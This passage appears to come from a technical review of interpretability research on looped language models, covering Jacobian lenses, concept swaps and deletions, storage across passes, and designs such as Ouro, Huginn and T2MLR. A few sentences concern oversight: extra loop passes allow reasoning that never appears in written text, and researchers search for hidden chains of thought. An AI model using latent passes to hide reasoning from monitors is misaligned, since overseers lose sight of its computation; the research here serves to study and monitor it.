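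To check whether J had given the block a new skill or selected one it already had, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair was trained only on the final answer, and the other was also trained to give the correct next node after every pass. With J, the models trained on every node could follow one arrow in 100 per cent of cases and two arrows in 13.2 per cent. The models trained only on the final answer could do so in 66.5 and 50.5 per cent. What J can produce therefore depends on what the block has learned.

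The experiments show that the state *can* select a step, but they give weaker evidence about what happens without J. The models in the table sometimes change speed partway through a walk, so a useful further test would be to swap attention patterns between a fast pass and a slow pass of the same unaltered run.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Ouro on a word puzzle in which each step removes the leftmost neighbouring pair of opposites. From "hot up down cold", the first step removes "up down" and the second removes "hot cold". Ouro learned to remove one pair per pass when it was trained with a target for every pass. A version trained only on the final answer could answer 255 of 256 questions about the first four removals by pass 3. They then trained a map for each version on puzzles with up to eight removals, using four passes. On new puzzles that needed five to eight removals, the version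 trained on final answers got 98.0 per cent right. The version trained on every removal got only 7.8 per cent right, presumably because it had learned to remove just one pair per pass. A large looped language model can therefore learn to work in steps, but this doesn't show that Ouro does so before fine-tuning.

### Ouro, pass by pass

Wang and Reid read the states of the unmodified 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro with a separate Jacobian lens for each pass. One prompt was a riddle about the currency used in "the country shaped like a boot". In pass 1, the middle layers showed only words related to the question's literal wording, such as "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in pass 2 and remained in passes 3 and 4. On an easier question, about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was already the top reading at the end of pass 1.

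For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of pass 2, but the answer, 85, didn't settle in the middle layers until pass 4. A model that followed written addition, working from right to left, would find the 5 before the 8. Reaching an approximate answer first and an exact one later looks more like refining an estimate.

Each pass seems to compute "Italy" again, rather than take the next step in the riddle or simply keep "Italy" as a stored result. The model has to identify the country before it can name the currency, so if each pass took one step, pass 3 should have moved on from Italy. Instead, "Italy" stays in the middle layers until the end.

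A longer version of the riddle asked which currency the country used before 2002, and Ouro correctly answered the lira. Wang and Reid counted the places in each pass where the lens found a given word. "Euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked at 259 places in pass 2 and then fell to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four passes. If the passes were redrafting the answer, we would expect a gradual shift like this from a wrong answer towards the right one. However, this evidence comes from only a few hand-picked prompts.

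Results on ordinary text cover many more cases. On this text, Ouro's top prediction after pass 3 already matched its final one for 92 per cent of tokens. The KL divergence from the final prediction was 1.7 after pass 1, 0.5 after pass 2 and 0.1 after pass 3. But most tokens in ordinary text need little reasoning, so these figures could hide a small number of tokens for which the fourth pass matters.

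Wang and Reid also cite Ouro's exit gate as evidence that the work is mostly finished by pass 3. The gate assigned average probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to stopping after passes 1 to 4. This is weak evidence, because almost half of the probability is on pass 4, and the gate's training included a bonus for spreading exits across the passes.

Wang and Reid also compare passes using lenses, each averaged over 1,000 texts. In Ouro, each lens measures effects on the state at the end of its own pass. Lenses for the same layer in different passes had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs. In Huginn, the lenses ending at passes 8 and 12 had a similarity of 0.9991. Wang and Reid describe this as one programme that runs repeatedly.

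But an average over many texts can't show whether the block takes a different step on a particular input, which is what the graph experiments tested. Also, Huginn's state has nearly stopped changing for most tokens by pass 8, so its lenses should be almost identical whatever the earlier passes did.

### Layers that set their own number of repeats

The models so far repeat a whole block a set number of times. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each layer of a 12-layer model with about 200 million parameters repeat by itself, up to three, five or seven times. After each repeat, a gate much like Ouro's gives a probability of stopping. The layer's output averages the states from all the repeats, weighting each by the probability of stopping there. Repeats have almost no effect at the start of training, and the model isn't penalized for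 using more of them.

Later layers learned to use more repeats than early ones. This began only after the model had become fairly good at predicting text, and at about the same loss in all the versions. The training loss measured only next-token prediction, so the extra repeats must have helped with that. We can't tell from this whether a layer is refining its result or taking a new step, but refinement is more likely, because a layer that repeats in place can't use anything the layers above it compute. In ordinary models, too, repeating late layers made predictions more confident.

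The benefits depended on the task. With up to three repeats, the model's error in predicting mathematical text fell from 2.163 to 1.687 bits per byte, compared with 1.801 for an ordinary 36-layer model that used about the same compute. On commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 47.7 to 50.1 per cent, but the 36-layer model reached 52.3. Frey and colleagues conclude that repetition helps a model work with the knowledge it already stores but can't replace the knowledge that additional layers store. They call these results preliminary, and the mathematical test measured how well the model predicts text, not whether it solves problems.

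### Which description fits which model

There is good evidence that small looped models trained on shuffles and graph walks work in steps, because researchers know the intermediate results and have changed them. How many steps the models take per pass depends on how many passes they had in training, how hard each step is and, in the graph models, the random seed. On ordinary text, Ouro's passes are better described as redrafting, though fine-tuning can make it work in steps.

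The retrofitted Llama and Parcae clearly repeat their layers' roles, but that is compatible with both redrafting and stepping, and the evidence here includes no pass-by-pass reading of either model on a multi-step problem. Huginn refines its state over about ten passes without the usual stages, and a separate search for a hidden chain of thought in it found little. Chained "mother of" questions would help here too, if all four models could answer them without fine-tuning. The people in the chain would appear one after another if a model were stepping, while the last one would appear early and become more certain if it were redrafting.

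## Do loops store what neighbouring layers and earlier passes computed?

Ouro and Huginn, the two looped language models tested most directly for storage, seem to recompute many intermediate results instead of storing them. Huginn loses a result within about two passes when its injected input changes. Ouro's later passes often undo an experimenter's change to an earlier pass, though some changes last. In ordinary models, content often persists from one layer to the next, but this doesn't mean that a layer represents what another layer did.

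### Four ways to keep a result

Suppose a lens shows "Italy" at one layer of a model and again ten layers later. The earlier result may have stayed in the residual stream, the later layers may have computed it again, or the model may have retrieved it from a separate store. None of these requires the model to represent that an earlier layer found "Italy", which would be a record of activity as well as content. The table gives an example of each from Newton's rule for √2, with the evidence that would identify it in a transformer.

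| What the system keeps | In Newton's rule | Evidence needed in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Content left in the stream | The current guess, x | Cancelling the original layer's addition removes the content from later states, but skipping the layers in between does not |
| Recomputed content | 2/x, worked out again at each step | The content returns after an experimenter deletes it, as long as the input is still available |
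| A separate store | A notebook that lists every past guess | Editing the store changes later results, even if the stream is left alone |
| A record of activity | A note that the last step changed the guess by 0.0025 | Later layers respond differently to the same content when a different layer or pass produced it |

A lens reading alone can't distinguish these cases, because all four can make "Italy" readable twice. A system can also combine them. Newton's rule, for example, carries x forward and recomputes 2/x from it at every step. The simple stopping rule for Ouro halts when the state barely changes between passes. It relies on a record of activity, but code outside the network makes the comparison.

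### What persists between the layers of an ordinary model

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured persistence in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the stream before each attention and feed-forward step, at the last token of each of 1,000 passages, and correlated each of its 4,096 entries with the same entry one step later. The correlations were already above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

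Fernando and Guitchounts found this surprising because the individual entries of the stream have no special meaning. But correlation has the same weakness here as cosine similarity. If a layer adds something unrelated to the current state, the correlation between an entry's old and new values is

1 / √(1 + r²)

where r is the spread of the additions divided by the spread of the old values. With r = 0.75, the correlation is 0.8. A layer could therefore add unrelated content three-quarters as large as the existing state and still produce a correlation of this size.

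They also found that mutual information, which measures nonlinear as well as linear dependence, fell sharply in the early layers. For normally distributed values, it should rise with the correlation, from 0.51 at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.16 at 0.95. They suggest that the early layers transform the information into a simpler, more linear form. The estimate might also be affected by the entries growing with depth, so this is weak evidence about what the layers keep.

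In a further experiment, they moved a prompt's state to various points on a two-dimensional plane and let the remaining layers run. The state stayed closer to its normal path when they moved it in the middle layers than when they moved it at the first layer or near the end. This could mean that later layers restore lost content, but the experiment used a single prompt and tracked only two dimensions, so it can't show which content returned.

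### Features that stay and features that turn

Whole states can look alike even when their content changes, so other researchers have tracked individual features. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether two layers share a feature.

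Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one dictionary on the states of all layers. They found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer could differ from token to token. They had expected a feature to stay on once it switched on, since the residual stream preserves what layers write. The spread of a feature's activity over layers was about 100 times greater across many tokens than for a single token. In larger models, features were active at more layers. The results were broadly the same when they first translated each layer's state into a common format.

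Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, found more persistence with a different definition of a feature. A crosscoder reads all the layers at once and gives each feature a single strength f, but a separate direction d(l) at each layer l. It then approximates the state at layer l as

state(l) ≈ constant(l) + Σ f × d(l)

where the sum runs over all features. Two layers share a feature if the same texts activate it, even if it points in different directions. In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side of it. The fading was often gradual, and many features remained substantial across most or all of the layers.

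The directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted a good deal, even where a feature stayed strong. This drift could explain why the two methods seem to give different results. If a feature's direction turns by 20 degrees at each layer, its cosine similarity to the original direction is 0.94 after one layer, 0.5 after three and 0.17 after four. A crosscoder can represent this as one lasting feature, while a dictionary with fixed directions needs several short-lived ones.

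A feature whose direction changes across layers is being rewritten, not just left in the stream. Lindsey and colleagues separately compared the stream before a feed-forward step with that step's output. They found many features on both sides, but the features' directions on the two sides were only weakly related. They suggest that feed-forward steps pass on many features with their content unchanged but along a different axis. Their note presents all of these results as preliminary, and a crosscoder can't tell whether a layer copied a feature or computed it again, because the same texts would activate the feature either way.

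### Why persistence is not self-representation

Suppose one entry of the residual stream starts at 0, layer 3 adds 5 to it, and layer 4 adds 3. Layer 5 receives 8, as it would if the two layers had added 2 and 6. Even a layer that draws on many earlier layers, like the aggregation layers in grown models, receives only their sum. It can use their results without representing which layer produced them.

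Real streams have thousands of entries, so different layers might write in recognisably different directions, and a classifier could perhaps tell which layer had been active. That would show the information is present, but later layers might never use it. To show that they do, an experimenter would have to keep the content "Italy" the same, change only the traces of where it came from, and find that the later computation changes. Correlations, shared dictionaries and crosscoders don't test this.

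### Carrying a concept across Ouro's boundary

Looped models allow a cleaner test of storage because each pass ends at a known point. Wang and Reid used the riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", for which Ouro's middle layers show "Italy" from pass 2 onwards. They asked whether the "Italy" in pass 3 was the same vector that pass 2 produced.

To find out, they averaged the Jacobian between the two places over many texts, multiplied the state in pass 2 by it, and checked whether the result still contained "Italy". The table compares this route with one inside a single pass and one in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model. The cosine compares whole states, not just the part that represents the concept.

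| Route | Layers crossed | Cosine for the whole state | "Italy" recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to the end | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle layers to the end of the same pass | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of pass 2 to middle of pass 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Across the boundary, the "Italy" component was about a tenth as strong as in the real pass-3 state and no stronger than unrelated concepts. The whole state was preserved better than in Qwen, so a general loss of information doesn't explain the failure. Wang and Reid attribute it to deep supervision, which makes each pass convert its results into a next-token prediction that the next pass has to convert back.

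Because the test averages over texts, it can miss a connection that works in every text. Suppose a signal of 1 arrives as 1 in half the texts and as −1 in the other half. The signal is transmitted perfectly in every text, but the average effect is zero. The result therefore shows that no *fixed linear* route carries "Italy" across the boundary, but the information may still cross in some other way.

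Ouro has no input injection, so pass 3 receives only the states that pass 2 produces. Those states must therefore contain either "Italy" in a different form or enough of the riddle's wording for pass 3 to solve it again.

### Changing one pass and watching the next

Wang and Reid's interventions help distinguish between these possibilities. In one experiment, they replaced one concept with another in the middle layers and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, if a question depended on France, replacing that concept with China should produce an answer about China. They ran 48 trials in each of four categories and made the change either in passes 2 to 4 or in a single pass.

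| Passes changed | All 192 trials | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 40 | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 48 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

The table shows the number of answers that changed as intended. Answers in the fourth category, numbers, never changed. Changing pass 3 alone worked in 29 per cent of all trials, compared with 38 per cent for all three passes and 21 per cent for pass 2 alone.

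When a change in pass 2 failed, it had usually taken effect at first. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 among all tokens at the end of pass 2 but fell to 44 by pass 4, while the original answer returned to rank 1. Wang and Reid conclude that later passes derive the original content again. When a change in pass 4 failed, it was because the original answer was already at rank 1 and the new one rose only to rank 11.

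The countries don't fit this account so well. A change in pass 2 alone worked in 31 of 48 cases, almost as often as a change in all three passes, so the later passes rarely undid it. The countries that Wang and Reid swapped may be easier to separate than the months, whose directions are more alike. But animals lost most of the effect, even though their directions are nearly as distinct as those for countries. Perhaps pass 2 had already turned the new country into a new answer, and Ouro kept that answer but not the concept behind it. The answer would carry over easily to the next pass because the state between passes is close to a next-token prediction.

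Deleting concepts also gives mixed results. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for a question's key concept in pass 2, all 42 correct answers stayed correct. When they removed it in passes 2 to 4, 30 did. This is consistent with later passes recomputing the concept, though they could also have relied on another copy of it. But when Wang and Reid removed the ten directions that best described each state in pass 2, 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct, compared with 37 when they removed ten random directions in all three passes. Later passes can repair the narrow deletion but usually can't repair the broader one, perhaps because it also removes the wording they would need to recompute what was lost.

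### Cutting off Huginn's input

Huginn seems at first much better at keeping a result. For a prompt about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", "Tokyo" was readable by the second or third pass and stayed readable through all 16. Wang and Reid also counted the readable concepts at every depth for a prompt about the largest land animal, and the count stayed roughly level after the first few passes.

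But Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every pass, so it could be finding "Tokyo" again each time. The average Jacobians suggest that it does. The prelude's output had about the same influence on a late pass as on an early one, while the influence of a state in the looped core nearly vanished within four or five passes.

Wang and Reid tested whether the state stores the answer by weakening the injected input partway through a run. If it does, a late reduction should do little harm. With the input at 75 per cent of its normal strength, at least seven of eight prompts still produced the same next token. At 25 per cent or less, none did, even when the reduction affected only the last four of the 16 passes. In one set of runs, they removed the input entirely from pass 8 onward. The answer's median rank was 11 up to pass 7, then fell to 2,749 at pass 8 and soon to about 40,000, which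 is no better than chance.

This looks like a very short memory, but the block always received an encoded prompt during training, so replacing that prompt with zeros might make it destroy a result it would otherwise have kept.

Replacing the input avoids this problem because the new input is a normal one. Wang and Reid took three pairs of prompts that differed in a single word and switched from one prompt to the other during a run. They tested 30 configurations, varying the direction of the switch and the pass at which it happened. In all 30, the final answer matched the new prompt, even when the switch came at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four. They conclude that Huginn continually recomputes its results from the injected input and has a memory of about two passes.

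The linear loop x' = a x + b e behaves the same way. Replacing e moves the loop's fixed point, and with a = 0.48, 23 per cent of the distance to the new fixed point remains after two passes and 5 per cent after four. Huginn starts from a random state, which encourages results that don't depend on that state. A loop whose result is completely independent of its starting state can retain only what the current input supplies.

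The effects of replacing Huginn's concepts also fade. Wang and Reid replaced concepts in three groups of passes, using a separate lens for each group, and 25 of 192 answers changed as intended. Replacing them only in the last group also changed 25, while replacing them only in the group before it changed five. An earlier change may disappear because the block recomputes the original concept, or because a direction fitted to one group of passes has little effect on another.

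### How far two models can be generalised

All of these results come from one preprint. Ouro and Huginn also differ in several ways, including the layers they loop, input injection, deep supervision, training data and size, so Wang and Reid say that they can't attribute Huginn's steady content to input injection as a design choice. Doing so would require models that differ only in injection.

The questions were also easy to answer again from scratch, since Huginn needed only about four passes to answer a new prompt. The test therefore can't show what happens when a result depends on ten passes of earlier work. Small looped models can keep results in such cases. In Zhang and colleagues' shuffle task, positions that a model had already solved kept their answers when the state at an earlier position changed. A model that follows one arrow per pass has to carry its current node into the next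 pass, because the prompt gives only the starting node.

The Jacobian lens shows only content that affects the token the model is about to produce, so it may miss a word held for later use. When Wang and Reid asked the models to remember lists of words, the lens found an average of 2.4 words in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in the much larger Qwen. A different way of reading the same states roughly doubled or nearly tripled these numbers, so they reflect the method more than the models' memories.

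### Asking a model about its own state

If a loop let a model observe its earlier passes, more passes might help it report what its states contain. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested this in *Loop as a Bridge* by running Ouro models of both sizes, with and without extra training in reasoning, for one to eight passes.

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, Ouro judged whether an answer was safe or whether a mathematical solution was correct. They also trained linear classifiers to make the same judgements from Ouro's states, using 16,000 examples for each task. A classifier that is more accurate than Ouro's written verdicts suggests that the states contain information missing from those verdicts. With more passes, the written verdicts generally became more accurate, while the classifiers slowly became less accurate. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the states became harder to read.

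Although the paper calls this self-verification, Ouro was judging answers it hadn't written. The safety examples came from an existing dataset, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the mathematical solutions. The experiment therefore shows how well Ouro's output matches information in its states, but not whether Ouro can observe its own computation. A falling classifier score doesn't prove that information disappeared, because later passes might store it in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Ouro also wasn't trained to run passes 5 to 8.

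The second experiment comes closer to testing for a record of activity. Chen and colleagues added a vector for one of 50 concepts to Ouro's state during a chosen pass. They asked Ouro whether it noticed an inserted thought and what the thought was about. Another language model graded the replies, and the researchers corrected the detection rate by subtracting how often Ouro reported a thought when none had been inserted. Ouro detected more insertions when they were closer to the last pass, but it got better at naming the concept only when the insertion was in the last pass.

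This may be because Ouro's later passes often restore the original content before the model answers, as they did in Wang and Reid's swaps. Success in the last pass is also ambiguous. Adding a vector for "volcano" near the end of the computation can make the model more likely to say "volcano" whether or not it has observed anything unusual. It might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Adding the same vector while asking unrelated questions would test both possibilities.

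In a similar test by Wang and Reid, Ouro's top answer was the inserted concept 31 per cent of the time. None of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 answers in Huginn or the ordinary Qwen model. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to deep supervision. If that is right, Ouro is better at turning its state into words, which isn't the same as representing what an earlier pass did.

### Sharing keys and values between passes

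Every transformer that generates text does have one store separate from the residual stream, the KV cache, which holds keys and values from earlier tokens. In a standard looped model, each pass has its own cache. The third pass on a new token can read keys and values from the third pass on earlier tokens, but not what the first two passes computed for the new token. Those results reach it only through the residual stream.

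When passes share a cache, early passes on the current token can use keys and values from later passes on earlier tokens. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *T2MLR* that both Huginn and Ouro can do this. Suppose the fourth pass on one token produces a result that no earlier pass had found. With a shared cache, the model can read that result in its first pass on the next token and build on it. With separate caches, it can read the result only in its fourth pass on that token, when little computation remains.

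Ouro doesn't seem to need separate keys and values from each pass while it generates an answer. Its GSM8K score hardly changes when it keeps only those from the fourth and last pass, so they apparently contain nearly all the information that later tokens use.

### T2MLR: a store for a middle-layer state

In an ordinary transformer, the early layers can't use what the middle layers worked out for the previous token. T2MLR, the design that Cai and colleagues propose, adds a store that sends a middle-layer state back to an earlier layer. Let h(t) be the state of token t after the last layer of a chosen middle block. The model then updates a stored vector R by

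R(t) = normalise(h(t) + R(t−1))

and mixes R(t) into the next token's state just before the first layer of the block. Learned gates decide how much of each entry to add. They start at zero, so training begins with an ordinary transformer, and in every task that Cai and colleagues studied the model learned to use the stored vector.

Older content fades unless the model renews it. If h(t) has the same length as R(t−1) and is perpendicular to it, each update shrinks the old content by a factor of √2, leaving 1/32 of its original size after ten tokens. But R also feeds the block that produces the next h, so the block can copy useful content back into the store. Long-term memory in T2MLR would therefore combine storage with recomputation, much as Huginn combines a short memory with a fresh copy of its input.

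Because each R depends on the one before it, exact training must process tokens one at a time. Cai and colleagues instead guess all the stored vectors at once and improve the guesses by running the middle block repeatedly, usually for 16 rounds. In tests at three sizes, this gave almost the same loss as exact training. After training, the model runs each layer once per token and takes at most about 8 per cent longer than an ordinary model.

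The table shows average scores on seven standard tests for models with about 135 million parameters and 30 layers. All but the last model were trained once on the same 10 billion tokens.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 42.83 |
| T2MLR, layers 1–30 | 43.36 |
| T2MLR, layers 13–18 | 44.14 |
| T2MLR, layers 1–6 | 42.74 |
| T2MLR, layers 25–30 | 42.87 |
| Whole stack looped twice | 42.99 |
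| Middle layers looped three times | 42.68 |
| Ordinary transformer, trained 2.24 times as long | 45.30 |

Storing a state from the middle layers worked better than storing one from either end, which fits the idea that the middle layers hold the most reusable results. But the advantage over the ordinary model is only 1.3 points, and about three-quarters of that comes from two of the seven tests. Cai and colleagues also haven't yet measured how much scores vary between training runs. The longer-trained ordinary model, which matched the training time of T2MLR with layers 13 to 18, did better than all the others.

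A synthetic task gives clearer evidence that the store does something ordinary attention can't easily do. The model had to keep track of five objects through up to 32 shuffles and look up a code for each arrangement in a table at the start of the prompt. A four-layer T2MLR got nearly every sequence completely right. An ordinary transformer and an older kind of recurrent network, both about the same size, failed to learn the task even with more than twice as many training steps.

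Cai and colleagues also added the store to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on mathematics. The model scored 39.9 on GSM8K and 18.0 on MATH500, compared with 35.8 and 12.8 for the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the store.

Of the designs discussed here, T2MLR comes closest to giving one layer a representation of another layer's activity. The stored vector comes from a known layer and enters through its own learned weights, so the model can treat it differently from the current token's state. The model may still use the vector only as extra content, and Cai and colleagues leave it to future work to determine what information the vector carries.

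## What does looping change for reading a model's internal states?

A researcher reading a looped model has to track the pass as well as the layer, because the same weights act on a different state each time. The usual tools are also more limited, since a lens aimed at the final output shows little of the earlier passes, and later passes may undo an edit to the state. Looping matters for oversight because extra passes allow more reasoning that never appears in the text a model writes. The state at the end of a pass can be easy to read, especially in Ouro, but it mostly contains a guess at the next token, not the reasoning behind it.

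### A layer number and a pass number

In an ordinary model, "layer 30" identifies a single step of the computation. In the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, layer 30 runs four times per token, and a concept that a lens finds there in pass 2 may be missing in pass 1. A claim about a feature or a circuit therefore needs a pass number as well. Wang and Reid combine the two by counting layer executions. With layers and passes both counted from 0, the number of a virtual layer is

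Ouro: v = 48 × pass + layer

Huginn: v = 2 + 4 × pass + core layer

where the 2 accounts for Huginn's prelude. Ouro's layer 30 becomes virtual layers 30, 78, 126 and 174.

Some descriptions of attention heads may hold for every pass through the loop. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tracked the heads in the last layer of the looped block in eight models. For each head and pass, they recorded eight statistics about where the head attends. They divided the change in these statistics between passes by the typical difference between two heads. A ratio near 0 means that a head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means that it changes between passes about as much as two heads typically differ. The ratios ranged from 0.02 in a retrofitted OLMo to 0.44 in the smaller Ouro, where about half of the change was a drift common to all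 heads.

A label such as "attends to the previous token" might therefore apply to a head in every pass. But these statistics describe a head's general behavior. A head that follows one arrow of a graph in pass 1 and the next arrow in pass 2 could have nearly the same statistics in both passes while retrieving different information.

### Unrolling the loop and fitting a lens

Standard recording software stores one state per layer, so each pass of a looped model overwrites the states from the pass before, without any error message. Wang and Reid avoid this with virtual unrolling. For Ouro, they give the software a list of 192 apparent layers, each corresponding to a single execution of a real layer. The weights stay shared and the model's computation is unchanged, but tools written for ordinary models can be used on it as if it were a 192-layer stack.

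One of these tools is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a state h_v at virtual layer v and a later target state h_t.
2. Calculate how a small change in each entry of h_v would change each entry of h_t. These numbers form the Jacobian matrix, ∂h_t/∂h_v.
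3. Average this matrix over many texts and token positions, which gives J_v = E[∂h_t/∂h_v].
4. Multiply a state by J_v and apply the model's own output layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens.

The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both a state's general tendency to make the model say a word and how the model uses that state in that particular prompt. Averaging over 1,000 texts keeps mostly the general tendency. The logit lens is the special case in which J_v leaves the state unchanged, which assumes that every layer stores information in the same format.

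*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is accurate only near the state where it was calculated, while the lens applies one average Jacobian to all states. The lens also names only concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues found its readings mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the same two limits, which also apply to looped models.

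### Why a loop needs several lenses

In an ordinary model, the lens usually targets the final state. Wang and Reid first tried this on both looped models, and it failed. In Ouro, the final-state lens showed punctuation throughout the first three passes, although lenses aimed at the end of each pass later found meaningful concepts from pass 2 onward. In Huginn, the final-state lens could read only roughly the last two passes.

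This failure is almost inevitable in a loop that settles. In the earlier linear loop with a = 0.48, only about 0.002 per cent of a small change to the state is left after 15 passes. A lens from pass 1 to pass 16 would therefore multiply the state by almost zero, whatever the state contained. Huginn's states settle, which probably explains much of the lens's short range there.

In Ouro, a state's effect on a distant target differs so much between texts that the Jacobians largely cancel when averaged. On a scale where the identity matrix scores 1, the average Jacobian scored 1.24 one layer before its target, but 0.13 to 0.3 when it spanned more than one pass.

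Wang and Reid therefore fitted several lenses to each model, one for the end of each pass in Ouro and, at first, one for every fourth pass in Huginn. On the prompt about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", Huginn's first lens ranked "Tokyo" at the top in passes 2 and 3, its second lens did so in pass 7, its third in passes 10 and 11, and its last in passes 14 and 15. Someone with only the last lens would have concluded that Huginn computed the answer near the end.

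Lenses can also create a false trend when they read states at unequal distances from the same target. For example, if a word is equally strong in all eight passes of a loop, but a lens loses half of that strength for every pass between the state and the target, the word will appear to double in strength with each pass.

| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
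| Actual strength | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One lens, aimed at pass 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two lenses, aimed at passes 4 and 8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A lens for every pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The word seems to build up steadily when read with one lens, but with two it seems to build up, vanish and return. Wang and Reid had this problem with Huginn, where readable concepts seemed to accumulate over the run. After they added a lens for every pass, the number of readable concepts stayed between 31 and 44 through eleven consecutive passes and rose to 92 only in the coda.

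### Using one pass's lens on another

Huginn may not need sixteen separate lenses. Wang and Reid's lenses for passes 8 and 12 are nearly identical (cosine 0.9991), but only for states that lie the same number of layers before each target. Shifting one lens by a single pass lowered the similarity to 0.43. A lens can therefore be reused for another pass if the distance to the target stays the same. But most of Huginn's states have nearly settled by pass 8, so the same lens might not work for pass 2 or 3, when the answer is still forming.

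Ouro's lenses transfer less well. Their similarity ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 at matched distances and was highest between passes 3 and 4. It averaged 0.716 at mismatched distances.

These similarities appear only when each lens stops at the end of its own pass. Wang and Reid also compared effects on Ouro's final state, where two executions of the same layer were no more alike than any other two (0.676, against 0.711 for all pairs). A layer's contribution to the final answer depends on when it runs, even though its weights are the same in every pass.

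It would also save work to build long-range lenses from short ones. For a single text, the chain rule allows this:

J(a→c) = J(b→c) × J(a→b)

Multiplying the average effects of individual steps can give the wrong average for the steps combined. Suppose two consecutive steps each double a change in one text and erase it in another. Each step has an average effect of 1, so the product is 1, but the true average over both steps is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. In Ouro, the product nearly matched the directly fitted lens, with a cosine of at least 0.94. In Huginn, the cosine ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so a long-range lens for Huginn has to be fitted directly.

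### How long an edit has to last

The Jacobian lens also supplies directions for editing. If u is the output layer's vector for a token, the token's direction at virtual layer v is

d = J_vᵀu / ‖J_vᵀu‖

Adding a multiple of d to a state h inserts the concept, and subtracting (h · d)d deletes it. To swap two concepts, a researcher transfers the strength of one direction to the other.

In an ordinary model, one swap across the middle layers may be enough to change the answer. In Qwen3.6-27B, it changed 42 per cent of answers as intended. The looped model Ouro came close to this rate only when the swap continued through passes 2, 3 and 4, because later passes tend to restore the original content. When the longer swap succeeded, the original answer fell from first place to a median rank of 294 by the last pass. Edits that stop earlier can be misleading. For example, deleting a question's key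 concept in pass 2 did no harm, so a researcher could easily conclude that the concept didn't matter.

Huginn has a different limit, in that an edit works only within about two passes of the target of the lens that supplied its direction, so the last group of passes matters most. Wang and Reid deleted the ten directions that best described each state. Of 28 correct answers, none remained when they did this in the last group, one when they did it in every group, and 27 when they did it only in the group before the last. Deleting ten random directions did little harm in any of the models, so the damage came from what the chosen directions represented.

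### Two lenses that disagree about Huginn

Two reasonable lenses can give opposite impressions of the same state, even in the right pass. Lu and colleagues found this in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, where Huginn had to solve short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 without writing any steps. They read each state with the logit lens, which applies the output layer directly, and with their coda lens, which first runs the state through Huginn's two coda layers, as the model does after the last pass.

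| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First core layer | Mostly numbers | General words such as "answer" and "clarification" |
| Fourth core layer | Unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse" | Almost entirely numbers |

The pattern repeated on every pass. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output has an unusual format because it has to suit both the coda and the first core layer, which receives it on the next pass. A graph of the answer's rank under the logit lens would make the answer seem to repeatedly appear in and disappear from Huginn's internal state, when only the format was changing.

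Wang and Reid's measurements don't fully agree with those of Lu and colleagues. When Wang and Reid applied the output layer directly, the probability of Huginn's actual next token peaked at the last core layer of each pass, where Lu and colleagues had found the logit lens least useful. Lu and colleagues measured ranks at the end of arithmetic prompts, while Wang and Reid averaged probabilities over whole conversations. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

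Lu and colleagues then looked for a hidden chain of thought. If Huginn solves 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, 6 should become prominent before 7. They chose 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, with single-digit intermediate and final results, and used only the layers they could read with each lens. Both numbers quickly became more prominent in the first few passes, with the final answer generally ahead of the intermediate result. In most examples this order reversed at around pass 6, and Lu and colleagues leave open whether Huginn was re-evaluating its answer.

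This is limited evidence against a hidden chain. Huginn got only 19 per cent of the full set right, and it may have answered the easiest sums from memory. Averaging would also blur the order of the steps if they happened in different passes for different questions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their lenses may have missed a chain. But Huginn's scores give little sign of one. On GSM8K without written steps, its accuracy rose only from 3.1 per cent with four passes to 4.9 per cent with 32, and was no higher with up to 256.

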